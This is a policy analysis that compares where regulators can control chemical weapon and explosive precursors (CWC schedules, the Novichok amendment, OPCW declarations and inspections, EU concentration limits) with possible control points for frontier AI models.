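# Where to control a general purpose technology that can enable mass harm: lessons from chemical precursors for frontier AI

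## What is a control point, and what makes one good?

A general purpose technology is used by firms across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term into use in 1995, in *General Purpose Technologies*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that can write text, program computers and answer scientific questions are a recent candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people using such systems at almost a billion.

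Some general purpose technologies are also dual use, meaning that the same equipment or knowledge serves both civilian and military ends or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes AI as dual use. A model that writes working software can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. A regulator therefore faces one technology with many good uses and a few catastrophic ones. A ban would eliminate the good uses too, and punishment after a mass attack comes too late for its victims. The remaining option is to intervene at a chosen step between the making of the technology and the harm.

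Chemicals pose an older version of this problem. A precursor is a chemical used to make another, and many precursors of weapons, explosives and illicit drugs are ordinary goods that farmers, paper mills and beauticians buy. Governments have regulated precursors for decades, and their experience may hold lessons for frontier models, the general purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

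A control point is a step at which the law can require someone to check, refuse, report or hold a licence. It falls between the making of a technology and a resulting harm. Upstream points are closer to the making of the technology, and downstream points are closer to its use and the harm.

### Two chains

The National Academies' *Domestic Chemical Supply Chain* (2018) traces how explosive precursors move through the American economy. A chemical enters the supply chain through a factory or a port. Carriers take it to distributors and wholesalers, some of whom split bulk loads into smaller packages, and from there it goes to industrial customers, farm suppliers, shops and online sellers. It leaves the chain when someone consumes it or turns it into something else. Companies document most of these transfers well, but the final sale to the end user is the hardest to document, especially if the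 buyer pays cash or the quantity falls below a regulated threshold.

The AI chain begins with chips. A developer runs thousands of them in a data centre to train a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters (weights) using very large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests (hosted access), or publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model (an open-weight model). Downstream developers modify the model or build products on it. A user works with the product and, in rare cases, goes on to commit a harmful digital or physical act.

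| | Chemical chain | AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Producers and importers | Chip makers and data centres, then the developer that trains the model |
| Passing on | Carriers, traders and distributors | The developer's own servers, or a platform that offers the weights for download |
| Final supply | Shops and online sellers | Companies that build products on the model |
| Use | The buyer | The user |
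| Act | Making and using a weapon | A digital act, such as breaking into a network, or a physical one |
| Result | Harm | Harm |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the AI chain to five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's files (initial harm) and sells them to a foreign state (impact). Measures on development and diffusion change which capabilities exist and who has them. Measures at later stages make capabilities harder to abuse without changing them. For example, the manufacturer can hide its staff's contact details, train them to spot fraudulent emails, or plant false documents among the real ones.

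The two chains also join, because someone who asks a model for help with a chemical weapon still has to obtain chemicals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, similarly says that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks and that models help with only some of them. It adds that existing controls on physical materials may do much more to determine the real risk.

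### Three kinds of rule on the AI chain

Every rule has a trigger, which is the fact that makes it apply to someone, and a duty, which is what that person must do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts AI rules by their triggers.

A model-level rule is triggered by a property of the model, so it applies at the training link. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

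An application-level rule depends on how someone uses an AI system, so its control points are the product and the user. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and health care. Developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

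An entity-based rule applies to companies that have a certain property. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, that property is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This rule also applies near the training link, but it can cover conduct that no property of a model captures, such as how a company guards its technical secrets or vets its staff.

A rule can be triggered at one link and impose its duty at another. A statute could use training compute to select developers, then require them to screen customers for hosted access or open all their security arrangements to inspection. Supporters of model-level rules want the burden to fall on a few developers, supporters of application-level rules want developers free to experiment, and supporters of entity-based rules want a target that changes more slowly than models do. Rules on the physical steps of an attack,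 such as requiring a licence to buy a precursor, are a separate category because they work the same way whether or not the buyer has consulted a chatbot.

### Five tests

How good a control point is depends on how many routes to harm pass through it, whether legitimate and harmful use look different there, how many actors there are to watch, how easily an attacker can bypass it, and how much it burdens legitimate users.

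A control can stop only attacks that use what it controls. In the United States, a substantial majority of recorded explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, gunpowders and pyrotechnic powder, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Even a perfect control on the precursors of homemade explosives would not prevent those incidents. Similarly, a safeguard on one company's model does not stop an attacker who uses another company's model or needs no model.

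Telling good use from bad generally gets easier downstream. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a user who asks for the best ways to hack a particular network. The user may be a criminal or a member of the network's security team, and the model's developer often lacks the context to know which. A chip seller knows even less, since the same chips serve either purpose. A shopkeeper selling a chemical in person may notice odd behaviour that an online seller can't see. AI developers can recover some of the missing context by looking at a user's requests over time.

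When harmful use is very rare, even a good filter can block many legitimate uses for each harmful one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one use in a million is harmful, and that a filter stops half of the harmful uses and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would block about 20,000 legitimate uses for every harmful one.

Upstream control points have fewer actors to oversee. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are a good control point partly because a few companies dominate several key steps in the supply chain. It also cites the hardware's physical nature, which makes large clusters easy to detect, lets sellers refuse a buyer, and makes computing power easy to measure. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. By contrast, 38,000 facilities submitted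 to screening under a US chemical site security programme, which by 2018 covered 2,570 of them as high risk.

The number of AI developers is small only at the frontier, which keeps moving. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule set at a fixed level of capability will therefore cover more developers every year, while a rule that follows the frontier will stop covering that capability.

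Attackers can bypass a control in several ways. They can switch materials, as the Provisional IRA did when the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals. It changed its tactics and kept up the level of damage. Attackers can also switch to other weapons altogether. Thresholds create another gap, because sites that hold less than the limit are not inspected. About 3,000 of the facilities that the US programme evaluated gave up the listed chemicals or cut their stocks below the limits, which lowered the danger at those sites but also took them out of the inspectors' view. And where attackers need very little, a control on bulk trade could account for almost all of the material and still fail. The National Academies report that in 2012 insurgents in Afghanistan could meet their needs for one fertiliser by smuggling in 0.1% of Pakistan's output.

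For the cost to legitimate users, Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake, times the measure's average effect on a misuse divided by its average effect on a legitimate use.

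If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, before counting the expense of running it. In the earlier example, if one harmful use does 100,000 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good, the value ratio is 0.1. The check catches 50% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses and completely blocks the uses it catches, so the targetedness ratio is 50 and the product is 5. If the check caught 10% of legitimate uses, the product would drop to 0.5, and the measure would do more damage than good.

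Upstream controls are further from the harm, so they are usually blunter and score worse on this formula. Anderljung and Hazell still think they are justified where later measures do not work well enough, where the potential harm is very large, or where the control barely affects legitimate use. An example of the last is logging a model's outputs, which need not stop anyone from using the model and can help police trace an attacker later.

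### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Suppose an attack takes three steps, each of which the attacker can attempt only after completing the one before, with invented chances of success of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The whole attack then has a 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%, chance of success. Halving any one of the three chances lowers the total to 2%, so a regulator who could halve any of them should choose by the other tests, and act where the control is hardest to bypass and burdens legitimate users least. Halving all three would lower the total to 0.5%, which is the reasoning behind layering imperfect safeguards.

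The same calculation applies to uplift, the amount by which a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available. A tool can raise that chance most at the step people find hardest. A model that doubles the chance of completing one step doubles the overall chance from 4% to 8%. The third step already succeeds half the time, so help with it can at most double the overall chance. Help with the second step could raise its chance of success from 0.2 to 1, and the overall chance to 20%.

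Alternative routes weaken a control. Suppose the first step has a second route with a 0.3 chance of success, and the attacker chooses the better of the two. Blocking the first route then lowers the total only from 4% to 3%, because 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. Halving the chance of a step that has no substitute would lower it to 2%. To get the same result at the first step, the regulator would have to reduce both routes to 0.2. If the attacker can try both routes in turn, and their outcomes are independent, the first step succeeds with a chance of 0.58 and the total starts at 5.8%. Blocking the first route again leaves 3%. The National Academies committee likewise advised governments to control many precursors together rather than one at a time.

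Real attacks fit the model loosely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each step of a computer attack as either a success or a failure, and describes this as a strong assumption. An attacker can partly succeed at a step, and some early steps, such as gathering information about a target, can hardly fail. Doing those early steps well makes later steps easier, so the figures for the later steps have to reflect the uplift.

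The totals can also be badly wrong. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), multiplying the estimates for each phase of one type of computer attack gave a 0.084 chance of completing the whole attack. An estimate from test evidence on a frontier model gave 0.60, about seven times as high. Small errors can produce a gap that large because they multiply. If the estimate for each of seven steps is a quarter too low, the product is about seven and a half times too low. Comparisons between control points are more reliable than the totals, because halving the chance of a necessary step halves the overall risk, whether that risk is 4% or 28%.

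## How do chemical regimes decide which substances to list?

Most chemical regimes work by scheduling, which means placing a substance on a legal list that triggers set duties. A company can check the list to see whether it has to report a sale, but the list can cover only the dangers its drafters foresaw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997, defines its ban by the purpose a chemical is meant for and uses lists only to decide what states report and inspectors check.

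### A ban defined by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article II of the Convention, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion.

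The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its terms broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activity. They also include protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

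Officials can observe the types and quantities of chemicals that someone holds, but not the purpose. A detergent factory has an obvious reason to keep a warehouse full of a weapon precursor if the chemical goes into its detergent, while a private person who manufactures nothing has no obvious reason to keep ten drums of it. The rule also applies to chemicals that are too common to list. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but it is now an ingredient of many commercial products and is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Chlorine that someone holds for an attack is still legally a chemical weapon. The rule also covers any newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it to hurt people.

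A ban this wide is hard to police. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, asks how the people who enforce the Convention can know whether someone intends a chemical as a weapon. Inspectors could not visit every site that holds something toxic, because much of the world's industry does. The Convention therefore has three schedules of chemicals that states must declare to the OPCW and that inspectors routinely verify. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so the ban also covers unlisted chemicals, although inspectors do not routinely check them.

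### Danger weighed against trade

The annex sets out criteria for each schedule. They concern how dangerous a chemical is, how close it is to a finished weapon agent, and how much legitimate trade there is in it. States must take these criteria into account, but the annex doesn't assign them weights or scores.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A history as a chemical weapon, enough toxicity to be one, or a structure and properties close to those of a listed agent | Enough toxicity that it could be used as a weapon | A history as a chemical weapon, or enough toxicity that it might be used as one |
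| Closeness to the final product | Can serve in the last single stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | Can serve in a reaction at the final stage, or is important in making a toxic chemical on Schedule 1 or 2 | Is important in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
| Legitimate trade | Little or no permitted use | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |
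| Examples | Sarin, sulfur mustard | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene, triethanolamine |

The danger criteria for Schedules 1 and 3 overlap. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, which would count towards a place on Schedule 1, but it is on Schedule 3 because chemical companies use large amounts of it to make many other organic compounds. Triethanolamine, a precursor of one of the Schedule 1 nitrogen mustards, is also on Schedule 3 because it is a common ingredient of toiletries and detergents.

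Thiodiglycol is a precursor of sulfur mustard, and its civilian uses include solvents for inks. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition for non-chemists, lists it on Schedule 2, one level stricter than triethanolamine. Both chemicals are precursors of Schedule 1 blister agents, and they differ most clearly in market size. World trade in thiodiglycol was only $3.82 million in 2022, according to *Organo-sulphur compounds* from the trade database OEC. That figure excludes what companies make and use within one country, but it suggests a small market in which strict obligations affect few firms.

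The duties differ accordingly. A plant that makes a Schedule 2 precursor generally has to be declared from one tonne a year, and a Schedule 3 plant only above 30 tonnes. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff gives a reason for the gap, which is that controls have to be better targeted the more good a chemical does. Treating triethanolamine like sarin would burden soap makers to prevent a very rare misuse.

However, a large market makes a chemical more costly to control but no less dangerous, and it may even make diversion easier to hide. The light duties make more sense given the threat the negotiators had in mind. Kelle recounts that they drafted most of the treaty in the 1980s and that their main concern was war between states. An army needs tonnes of an agent, but a 30-tonne threshold will not reveal an assassin or a small terrorist group.

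### Listing whole families

Some entries on the schedules name a single chemical, while others describe a chemical structure with variable parts and cover every chemical that fits it, unless the entry exempts it. The first entry on Schedule 1 covers a large family of nerve agents and gives sarin and soman as examples. If it listed only those two, a state could change a few atoms and make a similar poison that inspectors had no right to look for.

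Listing a whole family of chemicals also brings in some that are used in ordinary products. One entry on Schedule 2 covers almost any chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one small carbon group of a certain kind and to no other carbon. OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) lists the 49 Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were most traded between 1997 and 2014, according to states' declarations. That entry covers 22 of them, including at least ten flame retardants used in products such as curtains, polyester fabrics and polyurethane foam. The drafters exempted one pesticide from the entry by name, and such exemptions are the main way to narrow a family that covers too much.

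Listing families of chemicals also makes enforcement harder. A customs officer can compare the registry number on a shipping document with a list, but some members of a family have no number. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, has advised states not to rely on registry numbers alone. A variant of a listed chemical with different isotopes or a different spatial arrangement of atoms belongs to the same schedule, whether or not it has its own number. A chemist can easily check a molecule against a family description, but Kelle considers this impractical for many of the officials who do the work. Software could do the check, but someone would have to build tools that non-chemists can use, and states would have to agree on how to evaluate them.

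### How a list changes: the Novichok amendment

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War. Books and articles had speculated about them for years before the Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011. The Board found nothing it could verify, and the schedules stayed the same.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent of this kind in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning nearby in June killed one person. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on any schedule, but the attack was still illegal because the general purpose criterion already made the agent a chemical weapon.

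Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment at an OPCW meeting in April 2018. The amendment process could start only after a member state made a formal proposal, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did on 16 October. The OPCW's Director-General evaluated the proposal in December, and its Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, approved it on 14 January 2019. Russia had meanwhile submitted a package of five proposals. The Council rejected the package in February, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

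Any member can object within 90 days of such a decision. On 9 April Russia objected to the approval of the first proposal, and Burundi to the rejection of the second. Both proposals then went to the annual conference of all members. Russia dropped the disputed part, and the conference adopted everything else by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position on the first proposal after other states accepted Russia's additions. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) contains four new entries and gives their effective date as 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notice to members. Chemistry World reported that they were the first additions since the treaty came into force.

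The change took 27 months from the Salisbury attack and almost 20 from the formal proposal. Without the two objections, the first proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, about a year after its submission. Even an undisputed amendment is therefore slow, mainly because fixed waiting periods give governments time to object and then to prepare for new duties.

The two sides also disagreed about how wide the new entries should be. The joint proposal described two families, each with four variable positions that could hold carbon chains of up to ten atoms. Kelle estimates how many structures one such family allows:

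- There are 879 possible chains of one to ten carbon atoms, leaving out rings.
- Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options for each.
- The other two positions are attached to the same atom, so their order does not matter. They allow 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 different pairs.
- The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion structures.

The broad version of the two families covered an unlimited number of structures because it included rings and salts. Russia's version allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms and covered seven structures. Russia complained that the broad version might include substances of fairly low toxicity. Some academic researchers worried instead that both proposals together still left out agents of concern.

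The researchers were proved right in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was on no schedule. The listed families were practically unlimited in size but did not include it, because a family entry covers only the kinds of variation its drafters wrote into it. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete, and recommends that states reaffirm the general purpose criterion and clarify that it applies beyond war between states.

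The amendment was still useful. As Costanzi Research points out, it brought the new agents under the Convention's declaration and verification rules, which are especially strict for Schedule 1. OPCW (2020) guidance explained to governments what they now had to declare and which sites inspectors would visit. The OPCW also added expert-validated reference data on some of the agents to the database that its inspectors and partner laboratories use to identify samples. But potential attackers can also learn from a public list which structures are worth their attention. Delegates often raised that concern during the negotiations, and the Scientific Advisory Board asked governments to share what they knew in ways that would not help anyone make the agents.

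### Lists for drugs and for explosives

The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking has two lists of precursors, Table I and Table II. Most of these chemicals also have legitimate uses, according to the annual precursors report of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB, 2022), the expert body that monitors the UN drug treaties. Table I consists mainly of chemicals that become part of the drug molecule, while Table II consists mostly of common solvents, acids and other reagents. The duties for Table I are stricter. For example, an importing country can demand notice of a shipment before it leaves.

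A government or the International Narcotics Control Board can propose a new entry. The Board then assesses whether traffickers frequently use the substance to make drugs, and whether the scale of that production causes health or social problems serious enough to justify international action. It must also consider how important and varied the lawful uses are, and how easily both lawful users and traffickers could switch to something else. The Board's findings are decisive on scientific matters, but the member states of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs make the political decision and can add a substance by a two-thirds majority.

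This test is based on what traffickers already do. The drug trade is continuous, and police seizures show which chemicals it uses, so the Board can wait for evidence of frequent use before it recommends a control. Waiting for frequent use would be unacceptable for nerve agents, so the Schedule 1 criteria allow states to list a chemical that no one has ever used if its structure resembles that of a known agent. Under the voting rules, a single country cannot block a new entry in the drug tables, whereas two objections were enough to send the Novichok proposals to a full conference, where members sought consensus.

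The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, which has applied since February 2021, adds concentration as a criterion. Many of these chemicals are household goods at low strength. The regulation's first annex sets a limit for each restricted substance, and shops may not sell anything stronger to members of the public. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, the limit is 12% by weight. Member states can license private buyers up to a second, higher limit, which for hydrogen peroxide is 35%. Professional users such as farmers and manufacturers can buy above the limits for their work. A second annex lists chemicals that anyone can buy at any strength, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of them.

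A concentration limit can separate uses of a chemical that a list of names cannot. The Convention assigns triethanolamine as a substance to a single schedule, whereas the EU regulation treats weak and strong hydrogen peroxide as different products with different buyers. A concentration limit works only when ordinary consumers can manage with the weaker product. The European Commission can adjust the EU limits and extend the second annex by itself, but adding a substance to the first annex, which takes a product away from consumers, requires a full act of legislation.

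### The OPCW's advisers on AI and the schedules

Software that designs new molecules could produce candidates for the schedules much faster than states can add them. In July 2024 the OPCW's Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board. The group started work in January 2025 (OPCW 2025), with 15 members from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. It published its findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW 2026).

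The working group says that thousands of chemicals resemble known warfare agents, and that some not covered by current controls may be just as lethal. It proposes that the OPCW use AI to find these chemicals before anyone else does. It also suggests using software that plans chemical syntheses to look for ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors, which would expose gaps in verification. One of its 16 recommendations is that OPCW staff explore both ideas.

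Such tools could also be applied to the four entries that states added in 2020. Little public information exists about these agents, and the OPCW needs to know their properties to choose protective equipment and detectors. Models could estimate those properties from data on better-known compounds and identify other chemicals that states may want to add later.

In the Novichok case, the advisers lacked reliable information for seven years, and the formal procedure then took almost 20 months. AI may help advisers get reliable information sooner, but it will not shorten the procedural delay, which came from waiting periods and a diplomatic dispute. None of the group's recommendations would change the amendment procedure. A map of dangerous unlisted chemicals would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard it more carefully than a public schedule.

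The group states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it could contribute to certification standards for chemistry tools. The group recommends that OPCW staff keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. It also wants the OPCW to draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on these platforms, because monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment may miss some misuse in future. A customer could design a molecule with AI and order it from a remote automated laboratory without ever handling a precursor.

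## How do chemical regimes check producers and license sales?

Listing a chemical helps only if someone checks who makes it, who buys it and where it ends up. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers factories through company reports and inspections. Export controls add checks at borders, and European law requires shops to check people who buy ingredients for homemade explosives.

### From declaration to inspection

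A declaration is a required report of what a site makes, uses or trades. Companies send declarations to their national authority, the government office that handles the Convention in each member state, and it forwards them to the OPCW. The Convention binds states rather than companies, so the system works only where national law compels companies to report. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), 131 members have comprehensive laws and 62 have partial ones or none. Of the 88 states that declared facilities or activities for 2023, 20 missed the deadline (OPCW, 2025).

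The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty's inspection rules as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists what a Schedule 2 site must report. The company gives its address, the plant's capacity and the amount of each chemical it made, processed, consumed, imported and exported. It also states what the chemicals are for, including the types of product it makes and whether it sells to other manufacturers or to traders. In a second declaration, due 60 days before each new year, the company forecasts that year's activity.

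Companies must make declarations above one quantity threshold and accept routine inspections above another, usually higher, threshold. The UK government's guide for firms that may be inspected, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also gives the notice periods and time limits for inspections.

| Class of chemical | Declaration (amount per year) | Routine inspection (amount per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
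|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except by laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
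| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 200 tonnes of one that contains those elements | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The plants in the last row make no scheduled chemicals. They are included because a factory that can make many organic chemicals could switch to making a weapon agent or a precursor.

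The thresholds also apply to different activities. A Schedule 2 site has to add up what it produces, processes or consumes, and it remains subject to inspection if it passed the threshold in any of the last three years. For Schedule 3, only production counts. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and converts all of it into something else does not have to make a Schedule 3 declaration, although it holds more of the chemical than many producers do.

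### A plant that makes 50 tonnes

Suppose a plant makes 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical each year and nothing else that the Convention covers. That is above the 30-tonne threshold, so the company must declare the plant. Under the Schedule 3 part of FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the company reports its name and location, the plant's main activities, the purpose of the production and the range that the amount falls in. The lowest range is 30 to 200 tonnes, so the OPCW can't tell from the declaration that the plant makes 50.

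Because 50 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold, the plant receives no routine inspections. If 1% of its output, or half a tonne, went missing, no international inspector would look for it. The company's own government might notice, since it has to report national totals for production, imports and exports of each Schedule 3 chemical, with a breakdown by trading partner. The OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, but this would not reveal a theft inside the country.

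The treaty's drafters, who had armies in mind, left this gap deliberately to limit the demand on inspectors, since each visit takes a team of two to four. As a result, a mid-sized plant's declaration serves as a record that it has the capability. If another state later becomes suspicious, it at least knows that the plant exists.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025. The OPCW (2025) budget decision approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2027 figure would return to the annual target from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Most inspections go to the other organic chemical plants, the largest group.

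OPCW inspectors make an initial visit to every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold, normally within a year of its first declaration. They judge the site's risk based on the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily the owner could convert it to weapons production. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return. In the UK, Schedule 2 sites have received a visit every three to four years on average.

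For Schedule 3 chemicals, software randomly picks which sites to inspect. It weights the selection to spread inspections fairly across the world and to account for what the OPCW knows about each plant. No site receives more than two routine inspections a year.

The Convention also caps the number of visits per country. For Schedule 3 sites and other organic plants together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections if that is lower. The cap has a large effect on countries with big chemical industries:

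- A country with 100 such sites can receive 3 + 5 = 8 visits a year, so a site's chance of a visit is at most about 8%. Over ten years, its chance of at least one visit is about 57%.
- At 340 sites, the formula reaches the limit of 20.
- A country with 1,000 sites still receives at most 20 visits. The yearly chance is 2%, and the chance over ten years is about 18%.

These figures assume that all sites are equally likely to be picked and that none is visited twice in a year. The cap keeps a few industrial countries from receiving most of the inspections, but it also means that each plant is least likely to be inspected in the countries with the most plants. Random selection restores some of the deterrent, because a manager who wants to cheat can't know which year inspectors will come.

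### What inspectors check

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that output matches the site's declaration, and that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to a banned purpose. The treaty does not list checking for diversion as an explicit aim at Schedule 3 sites, and inspectors there see records only if they and the host government agree that this would help.

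A visit starts with a briefing by the company, which the Convention limits to three hours. The inspectors then walk through the plant and may look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes into and out of the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the waste treatment and the stores. According to the UK guide, they also tend to ask to see the medical room and the fire station. A plant that handles something much more poisonous than it admits would need different antidotes and safety equipment.

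For scheduled chemicals, inspectors then calculate a mass balance from the plant's records to check that everything that came in or was made on site is accounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 4 tonnes of a chemical and makes 60 more. It uses 45 tonnes in its own products, sells 12 and loses 1 as waste, so it should have 4 + 60 − 45 − 12 − 1 = 6 tonnes left. If the warehouse holds only 5, the company has to explain the missing tonne with invoices, delivery notes or production logs. In a plant that handles thousands of tonnes, a small theft can go undetected because it falls within the normal measurement error.

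Inspectors can also take samples and test them for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they rarely do. The OPCW planned six sampling missions in 2025, compared with 200 industry inspections.

Most discrepancies are trivial, such as an outdated company name, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious discrepancy, such as an undeclared plant, remains unresolved until the company and its government have acted on it. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors report if missing records or a lack of access prevents them from ruling out diversion or the production of a Schedule 1 chemical. This is very rare, and it suggests to all other members that the country is breaking the treaty. In the UK, the company could also face prosecution.

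### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies would resist inspections that gave their recipes to competitors, so the Convention allows "managed access". A company can cover equipment and remove papers unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many, so the company can't know in advance which one it will have to open.

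Inspectors may ask only for information that is relevant to the treaty. Before inspectors leave a British site, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime in the UK. But a company that hides too much still has to prove by other means that it complies, and the UK guide warns that routine use of managed access will arouse suspicion.

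### The inspection no one has requested

Routine inspections check what a state has declared. To reach hidden sites, the Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access. The inspection can last 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

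No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK guide. Governments rarely explain such decisions, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but the incentives are fairly clear. A request publicly accuses another state of breaking the treaty, and the accused can respond with a request of its own. The accuser has to name a place and a concern, which may reveal what its spies know. If a guilty state cleans up in time, the inspectors find nothing and the accuser has helped to clear it.

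States also have less confrontational options. In July 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan, under the Convention's clarification procedure, about allegations that it had used chemical weapons, and the parties began a dialogue. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits, and as part of these, laboratories identified a riot control agent in samples from the front line. The OPCW cannot open such cases on its own initiative.

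Syria shows that the milder options can miss important parts of a weapons programme. It joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW consistently reported that its first declaration was neither accurate nor complete. Members responded with special assessment and fact-finding teams rather than a challenge inspection. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, OPCW experts visited 19 sites, including 15 undeclared ones suspected of a role in the weapons programme. They concluded that the old government had deliberately omitted many important parts of the programme from its declaration.

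Challenge inspections may still deter some states even though none has been requested, and several states, including the UK, have rehearsed for one. Nobody can measure the deterrent effect from the absence of requests. The Syrian case shows that a legal right to inspect any site achieves little if no state is willing to use it.

### Trade between countries

The Convention also restricts trade with the four countries that have not joined it. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to them, a member must obtain a certificate in which the recipient's government lists the end users, quantities and uses, and promises that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred again. These rules affect very little of the world's trade because 193 countries have joined the Convention.

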